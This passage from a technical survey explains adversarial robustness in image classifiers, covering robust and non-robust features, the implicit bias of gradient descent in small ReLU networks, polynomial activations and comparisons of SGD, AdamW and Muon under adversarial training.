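Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s, under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.2 on pixel values between 0 and 1. They measured each pixel's correlation with the label as the absolute value of the average of yxᵢ. By the calculation above, a pixel should help under attack only if this value is at least ε. If the two digits are equally common, a pixel meets this threshold when its average brightness differs between them by at least 0.4.

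The robust classifier gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a certain threshold, while the standard classifier used even very weakly correlated ones. Some of those correlations may exist only by chance. In a sample of 10,000 images, an irrelevant pixel whose brightness has a standard deviation of 0.3 typically has a correlation of about 0.003 with the label. Standard training can exploit this correlation, but an attack of size 0.2 overwhelms it.

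The robust classifier was right on 94% of the training images without an attack and 76% under attack. On new images, the standard classifier had only 15% accuracy under attack. The standard classifier's weights had an ℓ1 norm of 41, so the attack could move its scores by up to 8.2. For the robust classifier, the norm was 14 and the scores could move by up to 2.7. The published test results for the robust classifier show higher accuracy under attack (74.65%) than without one (70.05%). This must be a mistake, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

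Tsipras and colleagues also removed the weak pixels without adversarial training, by using standard training on only the pixels most correlated with the label. When they kept only a few pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding less correlated pixels increased clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

The cut-off at ε is exact only if training maximises the average worst-case score, as it roughly does under a strong ridge penalty. When training emphasises the hardest examples, a pixel that correlates only weakly with the label on average may still help classify them.

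### Definitions of useful and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended the distinction from single inputs to functions of the input. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ.
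- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the average of the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) over all allowed perturbations is at least γ.
- A useful, non-robust feature is useful on clean data but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

For linear features, the worst case again has a closed form. Let f(x) = ⟨a,x⟩/s, where s is the standard deviation of ⟨a,x⟩. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that

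usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε‖a‖p*/s.

In the example with 10,000 weak features, the formula gives these values for ε = 0.08.

| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| One weak feature | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Average of all weak features | 0.97 | −0.97 |

Goh found something similar in photographs of trucks and frogs. He divided the images into uncorrelated linear patterns and measured each pattern's usefulness and its robustness to an ℓ2 attack. No single pattern was clearly both useful and non-robust, but a combination of many non-robust patterns was.

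He also pointed out a flaw in the definition. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though the part that the attack changes predicts nothing.

### Learning from mislabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether attacks on neural networks exploit useful features. They slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network assigned it to a chosen target class, and labelled the image with that class. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

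The new network's accuracy was 63.3% when the target classes were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When each original class always had the same wrong target, the accuracy was 43.7%. The visible content of those images consistently pointed to the wrong label, so the network must have learned something useful from the perturbations. This also answers Goh's objection for this experiment. If the attack had changed only the useless part of a mixed feature, the new network would have linked the useful part to the wrong label and done badly on ordinary images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that such features are also common in medical images.

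### Bugs as well as features

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) replied with adversarial examples that exploit no such features. Nakkiran's attack fools one network while keeping ten others, trained from different random starting weights, correct on the same image. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, it fooled its target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas PGD fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with a fixed wrong target for each class, the new network's accuracy on ordinary images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% when PGD had made the perturbations. His attack exploits peculiarities of one trained network, which he calls bugs.

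Another of Nakkiran's examples suggests that the training procedure can make a network vulnerable. The task is to distinguish all-black from all-white images with slight pixel noise, where 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand attacks up to ε = 0.9. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and a perturbation of 0.01 then changed its classification of almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The data contain no weak features, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

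Nakkiran also argues that the definition of non-robust features is empty, because for any robust feature, another function agrees with it on all real data but changes sharply just outside the data. Every dataset therefore has useful, non-robust features. The objection is weaker for linear classifiers, because if the data vary in every direction, two linear features that agree on all the data agree everywhere.

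The exchange ended largely in agreement. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the MIT group restated their claim that fixing bugs will not be enough to prevent adversarial examples, because standard training also learns useful features that an attacker can reverse. They wrote that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them.

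Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced both results and measured how common each kind of attack is. They checked how much successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network changed the average output of four copies trained from different starting weights. At ε = 3/255, about 40% of the attacks changed it by less than a tenth of the typical difference between the two classes, which suggests that those attacks exploited bugs. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. Adversarial training protected against both kinds.

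### The block feature model

The model of Tsipras and colleagues has one strong feature, and the attacker can change all features equally. Tanner and colleagues studied a more flexible model, in which features come in blocks. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels depend on a linear score with true weights w*, with or without noise. Each block has its own variance and typical size of true weight. The attacker may be able to move some blocks farther than others, and the designer can choose different limits for the perturbations used in training. All these limits use weighted ℓ2 norms.

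Tanner and colleagues define usefulness as the average of y⟨w*,x⟩/√d, where d is the number of features, and robustness as the average of its lowest value under attack. Both can be calculated for a single block of features. Suppose there are two blocks of equal size, no label noise, and an attacker who can move both blocks equally far. Features in block A have a standard deviation of 2 and true weights of size 0.5, while those in block B have a standard deviation of 0.5 and true weights of size 2. Both blocks contribute equally to the clean score, so each has a usefulness of 0.40. An attack with ε = 0.5 lowers A's value by 0.18 and B's by 0.71, so A has a robustness of 0.22 and B has a robustness of −0.31.

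Adversarial training has a lasting effect in this model only if features differ in this way. With only one type of feature, it has no safer features to move weight to, and the choice of training radius stops mattering as data become plentiful. In that case, the attack shifts the score by the same number of standard deviations of the clean scores, whatever the direction of the weights. Both errors therefore depend only on the angle between the learned and true weights, and with enough data this angle shrinks to zero for every training radius, including zero.

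Tanner and colleagues considered two blocks of features that were equally useful but not equally robust. They compared three defences of the same overall strength: one protecting mainly the robust block, one mainly the non-robust block, and one both equally. With plentiful data, stronger protection of the non-robust block raised the clean error and lowered the boundary error, so the robust error could rise or fall. A further proposition describes this trade-off for small changes in the defence and gives a condition that depends on the strength of the attack.

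Protecting every direction equally worked well because it already affects the non-robust features most. The same perturbation is small compared with the variation in a robust feature but large compared with the variation in a non-robust one. In experiments with CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, equal protection and protection in inverse proportion to each direction's variance were both effective.

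A linear classifier can become robust without losing accuracy if the attack acts mainly on directions unrelated to the label. A large enough training radius leads the classifier to give those directions no weight, which removes the boundary error, so the robust error falls to the clean error. If the attack acts along the true weights, removing weight also removes information about the label. An intermediate training radius is then best, and the designer has to find it by testing.

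The same distinction applies to the weak pixels in the digit experiment. Ignoring a pixel that correlates with the label only by chance does not reduce accuracy on new images, but ignoring many weak, genuine correlations can reduce clean accuracy.

### What does the selecting?

An example with three features, whose average products with the label are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, shows how the threat model and the norm each affect which features the classifier relies on. For each norm, the table gives the direction of the weights that maximises the average score when that norm is fixed, first without an attack and then under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.2. Each norm corresponds to the implicit bias of one optimiser.

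| Norm | Optimiser | No attack | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Coordinate descent | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| ℓ2 | Gradient descent | (5, 4, 1) | (3, 2, 0) |
| ℓ∞ | Sign descent | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |

The attack removes the weakest feature whatever the norm, and the norm determines how the classifier divides its weight between the other two. With the ℓ1 norm, the classifier gives no weight to the feature at 0.4 either, although the attack would not remove it.

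In the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, whose theorem about training depends on an ℓ2 penalty, an ℓ1 limit can make the classifier rely only on the strong feature even without adversarial training. In the same example, suppose we train on clean data with the hinge loss and require ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. With all the weight on the strong feature, the score is 1 on 95% of examples and −1 on the rest, so the average loss is 0.1. With all the weight on the weak features, the scores are about 0.04 and the loss is about 0.96. Mixtures are also worse than the strong feature alone. Standard training with this limit therefore gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack, the same as adversarial training.

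This works only if the limit on the norm is tight. With a looser limit, the classifier also uses the weak features, and when the limit is above about 16, their combined contribution usually outweighs that of the strong feature. Training without a penalty until the classifier fits every label also makes it use the weak features, because the strong feature is wrong on 5% of the examples. The data and the threat model create the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but the norm and its limit help determine whether standard training produces the accurate classifier or the robust one.

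The sharp cut-off at ε occurs only under attacks, such as ℓ∞, that can change every feature by the full amount at once. In the three-feature example, an ℓ2 attack leaves gradient descent's direction at (5, 4, 1). Ilyas and colleagues analysed ℓ2 attacks on two Gaussian classes, using a classifier that fits the mean and covariance of the data. Robust training reduced the influence of non-robust directions without removing it. At one attack strength, their formula divides the weight on a direction with variance 0.01 by about 14 and the weight on a direction with variance 1 by about 1.2.

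Even under ℓ∞ attacks, whether a robust linear classifier uses a feature depends on more than the feature's strength. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied a linear model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. All the features are equally strong when present. They proved that above some value of ε, the robustly trained model doesn't use the shared features but still uses the others.

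The loss compares the true class only with its closest rival. A class's own feature separates it from both rivals, but each shared feature separates it from only one, so the weaker of its two shared features determines the loss. If all the features have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the weaker one averages about 0.72. The attack can reduce any such difference between classes by 2ε, so robust training gives the shared features no weight once ε exceeds about 0.36. A class's own feature remains useful up to ε = 0.5.

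Wei and colleagues also proved that, in this model, giving the shared features more weight, up to the weight on a class's own feature, always raises the probability of a correct answer under attack, so ignoring them makes the classifier less robust. Smoothing the labels, so that the training target is no longer entirely one class, makes robust training keep the shared features at larger values of ε.

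### The superposition experiment

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested feature selection in a small nonlinear network. Gorton and Lewis had earlier found that adversarial training reduces superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has hidden units, so several features share units. Elimadi suggests that this reduction happens because the network drops non-robust features.

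The network linearly compresses 100 inputs into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. It applies a ReLU only to the output. Each input is zero most of the time. Elimadi multiplied 30 inputs by 6 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. Adversarial training used an equal mix of clean inputs and inputs under an ℓ2 attack, with ε set to 10% of the average input's length.

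At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust inputs. At the two highest levels, the network trained on clean data kept all 100 inputs, so the attack changed what the network represented.

The exact match is less surprising than it sounds, because any rule that drops inputs smaller than the attack would drop exactly these 70. Elimadi's formula gives an ε between about 0.9 and 1.4, while the non-robust inputs never exceed 0.2 and the robust ones are at least 4.7 when they are not zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens to inputs close to ε. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features, and reports no repeated runs.

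Unlike classification, the task also has no labels, so the non-robust inputs are the small ones, whereas Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features by how their correlation with a label changes under attack. Reconstruction is closer to a set of linear regressions, one for each input. In linear regression, training against a strong enough ℓ2 attack sets all the weights to zero, which may explain why the network dropped inputs completely instead of only reducing their weights.

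In another of Elimadi's experiments, all 100 inputs had the same scale. Their nonzero values were at least 0.78, and ε was about 0.3 to 0.4. Adversarial training still dropped more inputs than standard training. A cut-off at ε can't explain this, because every nonzero value was larger than the attack. The explanation may be the model's shared hidden units, which the linear classifiers above don't have. With shared units, small changes to several inputs at once can add up to a large error in the reconstruction of another input.

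## Does gradient descent find the robust solution in a nonlinear network?

With ordinary ReLU neurons and clustered data, gradient descent often finds a network that is accurate on new data but easy to fool, even though a robust network of the same form exists. With a different activation function or more detailed labels, it can find a robust network. These results are for small networks trained on clean data. Most of them concern two-layer networks and ℓ2 attacks.

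### Two meanings of margin

A two-layer ReLU network computes

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · ReLU(⟨wⱼ,x⟩ + bⱼ),

where the bias bⱼ shifts the point at which neuron j becomes active. Suppose that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, brings the exponential or logistic loss low enough for the network to classify every training example correctly. Theorems by Lyu and Li in 2019 and by Ji and Telgarsky in 2020 show that the direction of the parameters then converges to a KKT point of the problem

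minimise the sum of all squared parameters subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Lyu and Zhu's theorem about adversarial training is the counterpart for attacked examples.

Solving this problem maximises the margin relative to the size of the parameters. In a linear model trained by gradient descent, that margin is also the ℓ2 distance from the training points to the boundary, because the parameters are the weights on the input. In a network, the margin and the distance can be very different.

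Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) illustrate this in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* with d training points at right angles to one another. Point i is √d in position i and zero elsewhere, and half the points are labelled +1 and half −1. They compare a network with biases and a network without, each with one neuron per point. The table adds a network with one neuron per class and gives the values for d = 1,000. All three networks give every training point a score exactly equal to its label.

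| Network | Sum of squared parameters | ℓ2 distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, negative biases | 2,004 | 15.8 |
| One neuron per point, no biases | 63 | 1.41 |
| One neuron per class, no biases | 2.8 | 1.00 |

The sums assume that each neuron splits its size between vⱼ and the other parameters in the cheapest way, which doesn't affect the output.

The negative biases keep each neuron inactive unless the input is close to its own point, so a small attack can affect only one neuron. Without them, every other neuron is exactly at its threshold, and the attacker can slightly activate all 500 neurons of the opposite class at once. The biases improve robustness but make the parameters larger, so a preference for small parameters favours leaving them out. Sharing one neuron among all the points in a class makes the parameters smaller still and the network even less robust.

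### Robust networks that training does not find

Vardi and colleagues proved that this kind of failure is general when the training inputs have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and each label applies to at least a fixed share of them. With m training points, a single perturbation with length of order √(d/m), added or subtracted depending on the label, changes the trained network's prediction at every point. Yet a network with one neuron per point can require perturbations of order √d to change its predictions.

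The theorem covers every KKT point, so it avoids the difficulty with diagonal networks, where a KKT point need not be the optimum. It also holds for any width and any starting point from which training fits the data. Weight decay is unlikely to help, because a very weak ℓ2 penalty on the parameters favours the true optimum of the same problem, which is also a KKT point.

The harmful perturbation is a multiple of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so it depends on the data but not on the particular network. This fits the familiar observations that one perturbation can often fool a deep network on many images, and that perturbations computed for one network often fool another.

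For random inputs, the theorem allows only about √d training points, up to a logarithmic factor. Vardi and colleagues therefore ran experiments with up to d^1.5 points, for d between 100 and 1,000, and trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still changed the predictions for all the points whose scores were close to the smallest, which made up at least 92% of the training set. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made little difference. But the labels were random, so the experiments can't show what happens on new data.

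In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended the result to new data. Their inputs come from k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. The examples in a cluster share a label and differ from its centre by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 1 per feature. The training set must be large enough to include every cluster and can contain far more examples than features.

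They first construct a robust network with one neuron per cluster. For a cluster with centre μ, the neuron has weights 4μ/d, a bias of −2 and an output weight equal to the cluster's label. An example at the centre of a cluster gives that cluster's neuron an input of 4 − 2 = 2 and every other neuron an input of about −2. Only one neuron is active, and an attacker needs a perturbation longer than √d/8 to change the prediction. No classifier can be robust to perturbations larger than order √d, because clusters with different labels are only about that far apart.

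Frei and colleagues then proved that every KKT point classifies almost all new examples correctly, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes almost all of those predictions. The result holds when each label covers at least a fixed share of the clusters.

A linear classifier with weights Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ/d, summed over clusters, has the same weakness. It gives each cluster centre a score of about 1 or −1, and its weights have length about √(k/d), so each centre is about √(d/k) from the boundary. The attacker moves the input slightly along all k cluster directions at once. The constructed network responds to only one of those directions near any example, but the proof shows that the trained networks respond to all of them. When the clusters are tight, even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is much more robust than the trained network.

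The theorem's conditions are demanding. For ten clusters at exact right angles, they require about 51 million features if the noise has standard deviation 1. With much weaker noise (standard deviation 1/√d), about 3,400 features are enough. Later experiments found the same weakness with a few thousand features or fewer, so the theorem probably requires more features than the weakness needs to appear.

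### Neurons that average cluster centres

The KKT theorems don't describe individual neurons. Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that when training starts from very small weights, ReLU neurons learn only the average direction of each class. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Feature Averaging* for a slightly simpler network, in which gradient descent trains the neurons but not their output weights.

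While the weights are small, all training examples have nearly the same influence on the gradient. A neuron with a positive output weight moves towards the positive examples that activate it and away from the negative ones. Nothing makes it specialise in one positive cluster, so it ends up pointing almost equally towards all of them. Neurons with negative output weights do the same for the negative clusters. The biases stay too small to separate the clusters.

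Dividing all inputs by √d gives the cluster centres length 1. With k clusters, the averaging network's boundary is then 1/√k from each centre, which is 0.32 for ten clusters and 0.10 for 100. The best possible distance is √2/2, or about 0.71, half the distance between two centres. Averaging therefore reduces robustness modestly when there are few clusters and severely when there are many.

The theorem of Li, Pan and colleagues applies after a finite number of training steps, so the vulnerability does not depend on a limit that practical training might never approach. But its assumptions are even further from practice than those of Frei and colleagues. For k clusters, the number of features must grow at least as fast as k¹⁰ and the number of training examples at least as fast as k⁷. Ignoring constants, ten clusters would require ten billion features and ten million examples.

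### More detailed labels

Li, Pan and colleagues also proved that gradient descent can find a robust network if the labels identify the cluster instead of only the class. The network then has one output per cluster, and a softmax turns these outputs into probabilities. To predict the original class, the network adds up the probabilities of the clusters in each class. With these labels, each neuron aligns with a single cluster centre, and the classifier withstands attacks of order √d in the original units.

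Averaging no longer suits the training task, because a neuron that responds to several clusters in the same class makes them harder to tell apart. However, a vulnerable network can still fit the labels. Li, Pan and colleagues constructed one that identifies the clusters almost perfectly, with a loss close to zero, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes its predicted class. Each of its neurons combines its own cluster centre with the sum of all the centres in the class. Gradient descent doesn't find this network, so its implicit bias helps robustness here.

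The mechanism was tested on synthetic data with ten clusters and 3,072 features. With two labels, each neuron's weights were about equally aligned with all five cluster centres in its class. With ten labels, they were aligned mainly with one centre. The same pattern appeared for CIFAR-10 photographs when the ten classes were divided into two groups of five. This test started with a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained only a small two-layer ReLU network at the end. The earlier layers had probably already separated the ten classes, so the small network's inputs were more like the theory's clusters than raw photographs are.

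To compare robustness, Li, Pan and colleagues also trained deep networks from scratch to tell odd from even MNIST digits and to separate the two groups of CIFAR-10 classes, using either two or ten labels. As the ℓ2 attacks grew stronger, the networks trained with ten labels kept higher accuracy than those trained with two on both datasets. The small networks on synthetic data showed the same pattern.

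In these tests, the researchers made predictions by adding the raw outputs for each group and subtracting one total from the other, whereas the theorem's rule adds softmax probabilities. For ten noiseless clusters of length 1 with perfectly specialised neurons, the raw-output rule would give a distance of 0.41, compared with 0.32 for averaging. The softmax rule would give nearly 0.71 once the outputs are large, because it then depends almost entirely on the largest output. The synthetic experiment may therefore understate what the theorem predicts.

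### A different activation function

Min and Vidal kept the two labels and changed the neurons. Their polynomial ReLU has a degree q, and a neuron with weights w produces

ReLU(⟨w,x⟩)^q / ‖w‖₂^(q−1).

When q = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, it equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the (q − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. A higher degree therefore weakens a neuron's response to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

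This changes which network has the smallest parameters. Suppose one class has six clusters whose centres are orthogonal unit vectors. A neuron that points towards their average has a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with each centre. The table compares the smallest sums of squared parameters that give all six centres a score of 1.

| Degree q | One averaging neuron | Six specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
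| 1 | 4.9 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 29.4 | 12 |

The same preference for small parameters favours averaging below degree 2 and specialised neurons above it.

A higher polynomial degree also makes a network of specialised neurons more robust without changing its weights. With ordinary ReLUs and no biases, an attacker can slightly activate many neurons of the opposite class, as in the example with 1,000 points. With q = 3, a response of 0.01 becomes 0.000001, so many small responses add up to little. The polynomial therefore suppresses small responses, as the negative biases do in the constructed ReLU network.

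Min and Vidal (2024) proved how robust two constructed classifiers are, but not that training finds either. An attack slightly larger than 1/√k defeats the averaging classifier. The classifier with specialised neurons withstands attacks up to nearly √2/2 for any degree q of at least 2. They conjectured that gradient flow from small weights finds the averaging classifier when q = 1 and the specialised one when q is 3 or somewhat higher. If q is too high, the neurons hardly respond to anything and the gradients vanish.

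Min and Vidal supported the conjecture with a theorem about the start of training, when the weights are still small and mainly change direction. Suppose a neuron has cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 with two cluster centres in its class. Both centres pull on it equally when q = 1, but the nearer one pulls four times as hard when q = 3. They showed that a neuron close to the average direction moves towards it when q = 1 and away from it when q is at least 3. The theorem assumes that the training data consist only of the exact cluster centres.

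In simulations with ten clusters and 1,000 features, training produced networks close to the predicted ones, and the network with q = 3 was much more robust. When Min and Vidal trained networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, higher degrees also made them more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and slightly more accurate on clean images. These runs used Adam and ordinary starting weights instead of very small ones.

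The neurons did not learn individual digits, however, so the digit experiment does not confirm the proposed mechanism. Min and Vidal suggest that the polynomial networks preserve more varied internal features. The robustness gain also appeared when they trained networks to recognise all ten digits, a task without the hidden clusters that the theory assumes.

### A proof that training finds the robust network

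In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved the conjecture for polynomial ReLUs of any degree above 2. The cluster centres in an orthonormal Gaussian mixture model (GMM) have length 1 and are at exact right angles to each other. The noise around each centre has a typical total length α, spread evenly over all the features.

They first determined that no classifier can reliably withstand ℓ2 attacks of size √2/2. In high dimensions, the noise barely changes an example's position along any one direction, so the distance between two clusters along the line joining their centres stays close to √2. A classifier that chooses the nearest cluster centre nearly reaches the robustness limit and is also nearly the most accurate on clean data. Accuracy and robustness therefore don't conflict here, unlike in the data model of Tsipras and colleagues.

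The proof divides training into two phases. In the first, the neurons turn towards the nearest centre in their own class while their weights remain tiny. In the second, the weights grow until the neurons assigned to each centre together produce a score close to 1. If the noise is small enough, the resulting network withstands attacks of size nearly √2/2.

The proof uses the squared loss and covers only a finite period of training, not the limit. It also requires that, for each centre, at least one neuron starts clearly closer in angle to that centre than to the others. Random starting weights don't meet this condition in high dimensions, because they are at almost the same angle to every centre. Min and Vidal found in simulations that training still reached the robust classifier, but they have not proved it.

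The starting weights must be about α^(8k) in size, up to logarithmic factors. With α = 0.1 and k = 10 clusters, this is on the order of 10⁻⁸⁰, far below the 10⁻⁷ that worked in the 2024 simulations.

Starting weights need to be fairly small in practice. The training inputs lie close to the few directions that contain the cluster centres, and training hardly changes a neuron's weights in other directions. Large random starting weights can therefore remain in those other directions, where an attacker can exploit them. Min and Vidal observed this problem in their simulations and cite a result on it by Melamed and colleagues.

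With 20 clusters and 2,000 features, four common models failed to find a robust classifier: a two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a network with the smooth tanh activation, and logistic regression. A polynomial ReLU network with q = 3 came close to the best possible radius. Adding layers or changing the activation function is therefore not enough in itself.

### The right limit, reached slowly

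In the two-neuron network of Smorodinsky and colleagues, described earlier, gradient descent does head towards the most robust boundary, but very slowly. The network computes ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂). Once each neuron responds to only one training point and training has gone on for a while, the boundary is at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting values, while the denominator grows only like ln t, so the boundary approaches its best position, 0, very slowly.

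Training can even make this network less robust at first. Standard random initialisation sets the biases to zero, which puts the boundary exactly at 0 if the weights have the right signs. Suppose w₁ starts at 2.8 and w₂ at −0.2. The first neuron already gives its training point a high score, so training changes the second neuron more, and its bias rises faster. With a step size of 0.1, the boundary moves to about 0.21 after 300 steps and is still at about 0.10 after a million. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that this kind of slow recovery occurs with a fixed positive probability under standard random initialisation.

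This network loses much less robustness than those in the clustered examples. Even at its worst, it keeps about 79% of the best possible margin. With 100 clusters, an averaging network has only 14% of the best possible radius, and training the averaging network for longer does not help because the KKT points are vulnerable.

### Optimiser, activation or labels?

The vulnerability comes from combining gradient descent with ReLU neurons and two labels. Gradient descent favours small parameters, and in this setting averaging the clusters keeps the parameters small. With a different activation or different labels, gradient descent finds robust networks. The activation and labels don't determine the result alone, because ReLU networks with two labels also have robust solutions and networks with cluster labels also have vulnerable ones, but gradient descent finds neither.

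The two remedies also change more than the implicit bias. A polynomial ReLU network can express different functions from a ReLU network. More detailed labels give the learner new information and require someone to identify the clusters first.

The proofs about individual neurons, both for averaging and for specialisation, need small starting weights. The theorems of Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues don't, so different starting weights would not make an ordinary two-layer ReLU network robust on their data.

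All of these networks were trained on clean examples. Adversarial training could rule out averaging directly. With 100 clusters, the averaging network's boundary is 0.10 from each centre, so under an attack with ε = 0.3 it would misclassify almost every training example. Any network with a low robust training loss must therefore differ from the averaging network. But gradient descent may not find such a network, because the robust loss is not convex in the parameters of a ReLU network.

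The results also depend heavily on the geometry of the data. The cluster centres are nearly at right angles to each other, and a nearest-centre rule is both accurate and robust. Raw photographs don't have this structure, but the internal features of trained networks may come closer to it. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate clusters in such features to seek formal guarantees of robustness.

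None of the theorems compares gradient descent with another optimiser. In the example with 1,000 training points, the solution with one neuron per class also has the smallest parameters in the ℓ1 norm, which coordinate descent favours. If all three networks have 1,000 neurons, so that each can use many neurons for each class, this solution also has the smallest parameters in the ℓ∞ norm, which sign descent favours. Switching to either optimiser might therefore leave the network just as vulnerable.

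## How much does the choice of optimiser change robustness in deep networks?

In experiments on image classifiers, changing only the optimiser has typically changed robust accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points. No optimiser is the most robust on every architecture, and the linear theory doesn't predict which one will be best. Stopping training at the right time can matter as much as the choice of optimiser, and adding millions of synthetic images appears to matter more.

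### Sign descent and gradient descent on handwritten digits

Tsilivis and colleagues used gradient descent and sign descent to train small networks on MNIST against ℓ∞ attacks. In their first experiment, ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases learned to distinguish 2s from 7s using 100 images. The two optimisers gave about the same test accuracy on clean data. With ε = 0.2 in both training and testing, sign descent's robust accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher on average over three runs.

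Both optimisers reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the gap isn't because one of them fit the data less well. But the direction of the gap is the opposite of what the linear theory predicts. In a linear model, sign descent suits ℓ1 attacks, and in the earlier examples it had the smallest ℓ∞ margin of the three steepest descent methods.

The order reversed in the second experiment, which used a standard convolutional network and all ten digits. Gradient descent was more robust, and its lead grew as the training set shrank and as ε rose. Unlike the first network, the second had biases, and its starting weights were of ordinary size rather than a hundred times smaller. The loss function and the number of classes also changed, so it is unclear whether the convolutions or another difference caused the reversal.

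The learning rates also complicate the comparison. Both optimisers used a rate of 0.00001 in the first experiment, but the same rate isn't equivalent for the two, because sign descent moves every weight by exactly that amount while gradient descent multiplies the rate by the gradient. In the second experiment, gradient descent used 0.1 and sign descent used 0.0001, because sign descent diverged at the higher rates that Tsilivis and colleagues tried.

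The reversal means a designer cannot rank two optimisers from the threat model alone and has to test them on the architecture they plan to use. A weaker prediction of the linear theory, that the optimiser matters more under attack than on clean data, held in both experiments.

### SGD, AdamW and Muon on CIFAR-10

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on small random batches), AdamW and Muon on much larger networks. They trained each network for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 for networks trained against the same attack. Each cell shows the accuracy of the best checkpoint, chosen on a small validation set, followed by that of the last checkpoint.

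| Network | Parameters | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | **45.81** / 41.73 | 39.64 / 38.63 | 43.86 / **43.68** |
| WRN-34-10 | 48 million | 44.11 / 37.23 | 42.47 / 41.38 | **46.71** / **43.81** |
| WRN-34-20 | 193 million | 41.12 / 39.17 | 42.59 / 40.91 | **46.58** / **46.76** |
| ViT-B | 86 million | **30.97** / **26.15** | 12.12 / 12.93 | 30.36 / 19.93 |
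| ViT-L | 303 million | **34.26** / **25.61** | 12.85 / 6.13 | 31.79 / 23.03 |

The first three are convolutional networks (WRN stands for Wide ResNet). The other two are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them together.

On PreActResNet-18, the ranking of SGD and Muon depends on when training stops. SGD leads by 1.95 points at the best checkpoint but trails by the same margin at the last one. Muon leads on both Wide ResNets, and SGD leads on both transformers.

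The transformers trained with AdamW provide little evidence about its implicit bias. Even without an attack, they classified only about 17% to 18% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. They had failed to learn the task, so they can't show which solution AdamW tends to reach among those that fit the data.

On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. On 2,000 validation images, the best checkpoints had ℓ∞ robust accuracies of 22.22% for SGD, 19.04% for Muon and 7.62% for AdamW. By the last checkpoint, all three were between 7% and 10%. Yan and colleagues suspect that Muon needs more tuning at this scale and don't treat the result as final.

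### Was the comparison fair?

Yan and colleagues don't describe a search for the best learning rate for each optimiser on CIFAR-10. They give a single initial rate of 1.0 for the convolutional networks and 0.001 for the transformers, though they lowered the transformer rate to 0.00005 for AdamW to stabilise training. A rate of 1.0 is high for SGD and would be extremely high for AdamW, whose default in PyTorch is 0.001, so AdamW may have run at some other rate that the paper doesn't give. They also don't report error bars or the number of seeds, so a gap of 2 points could easily shrink or reverse in a second set of runs.

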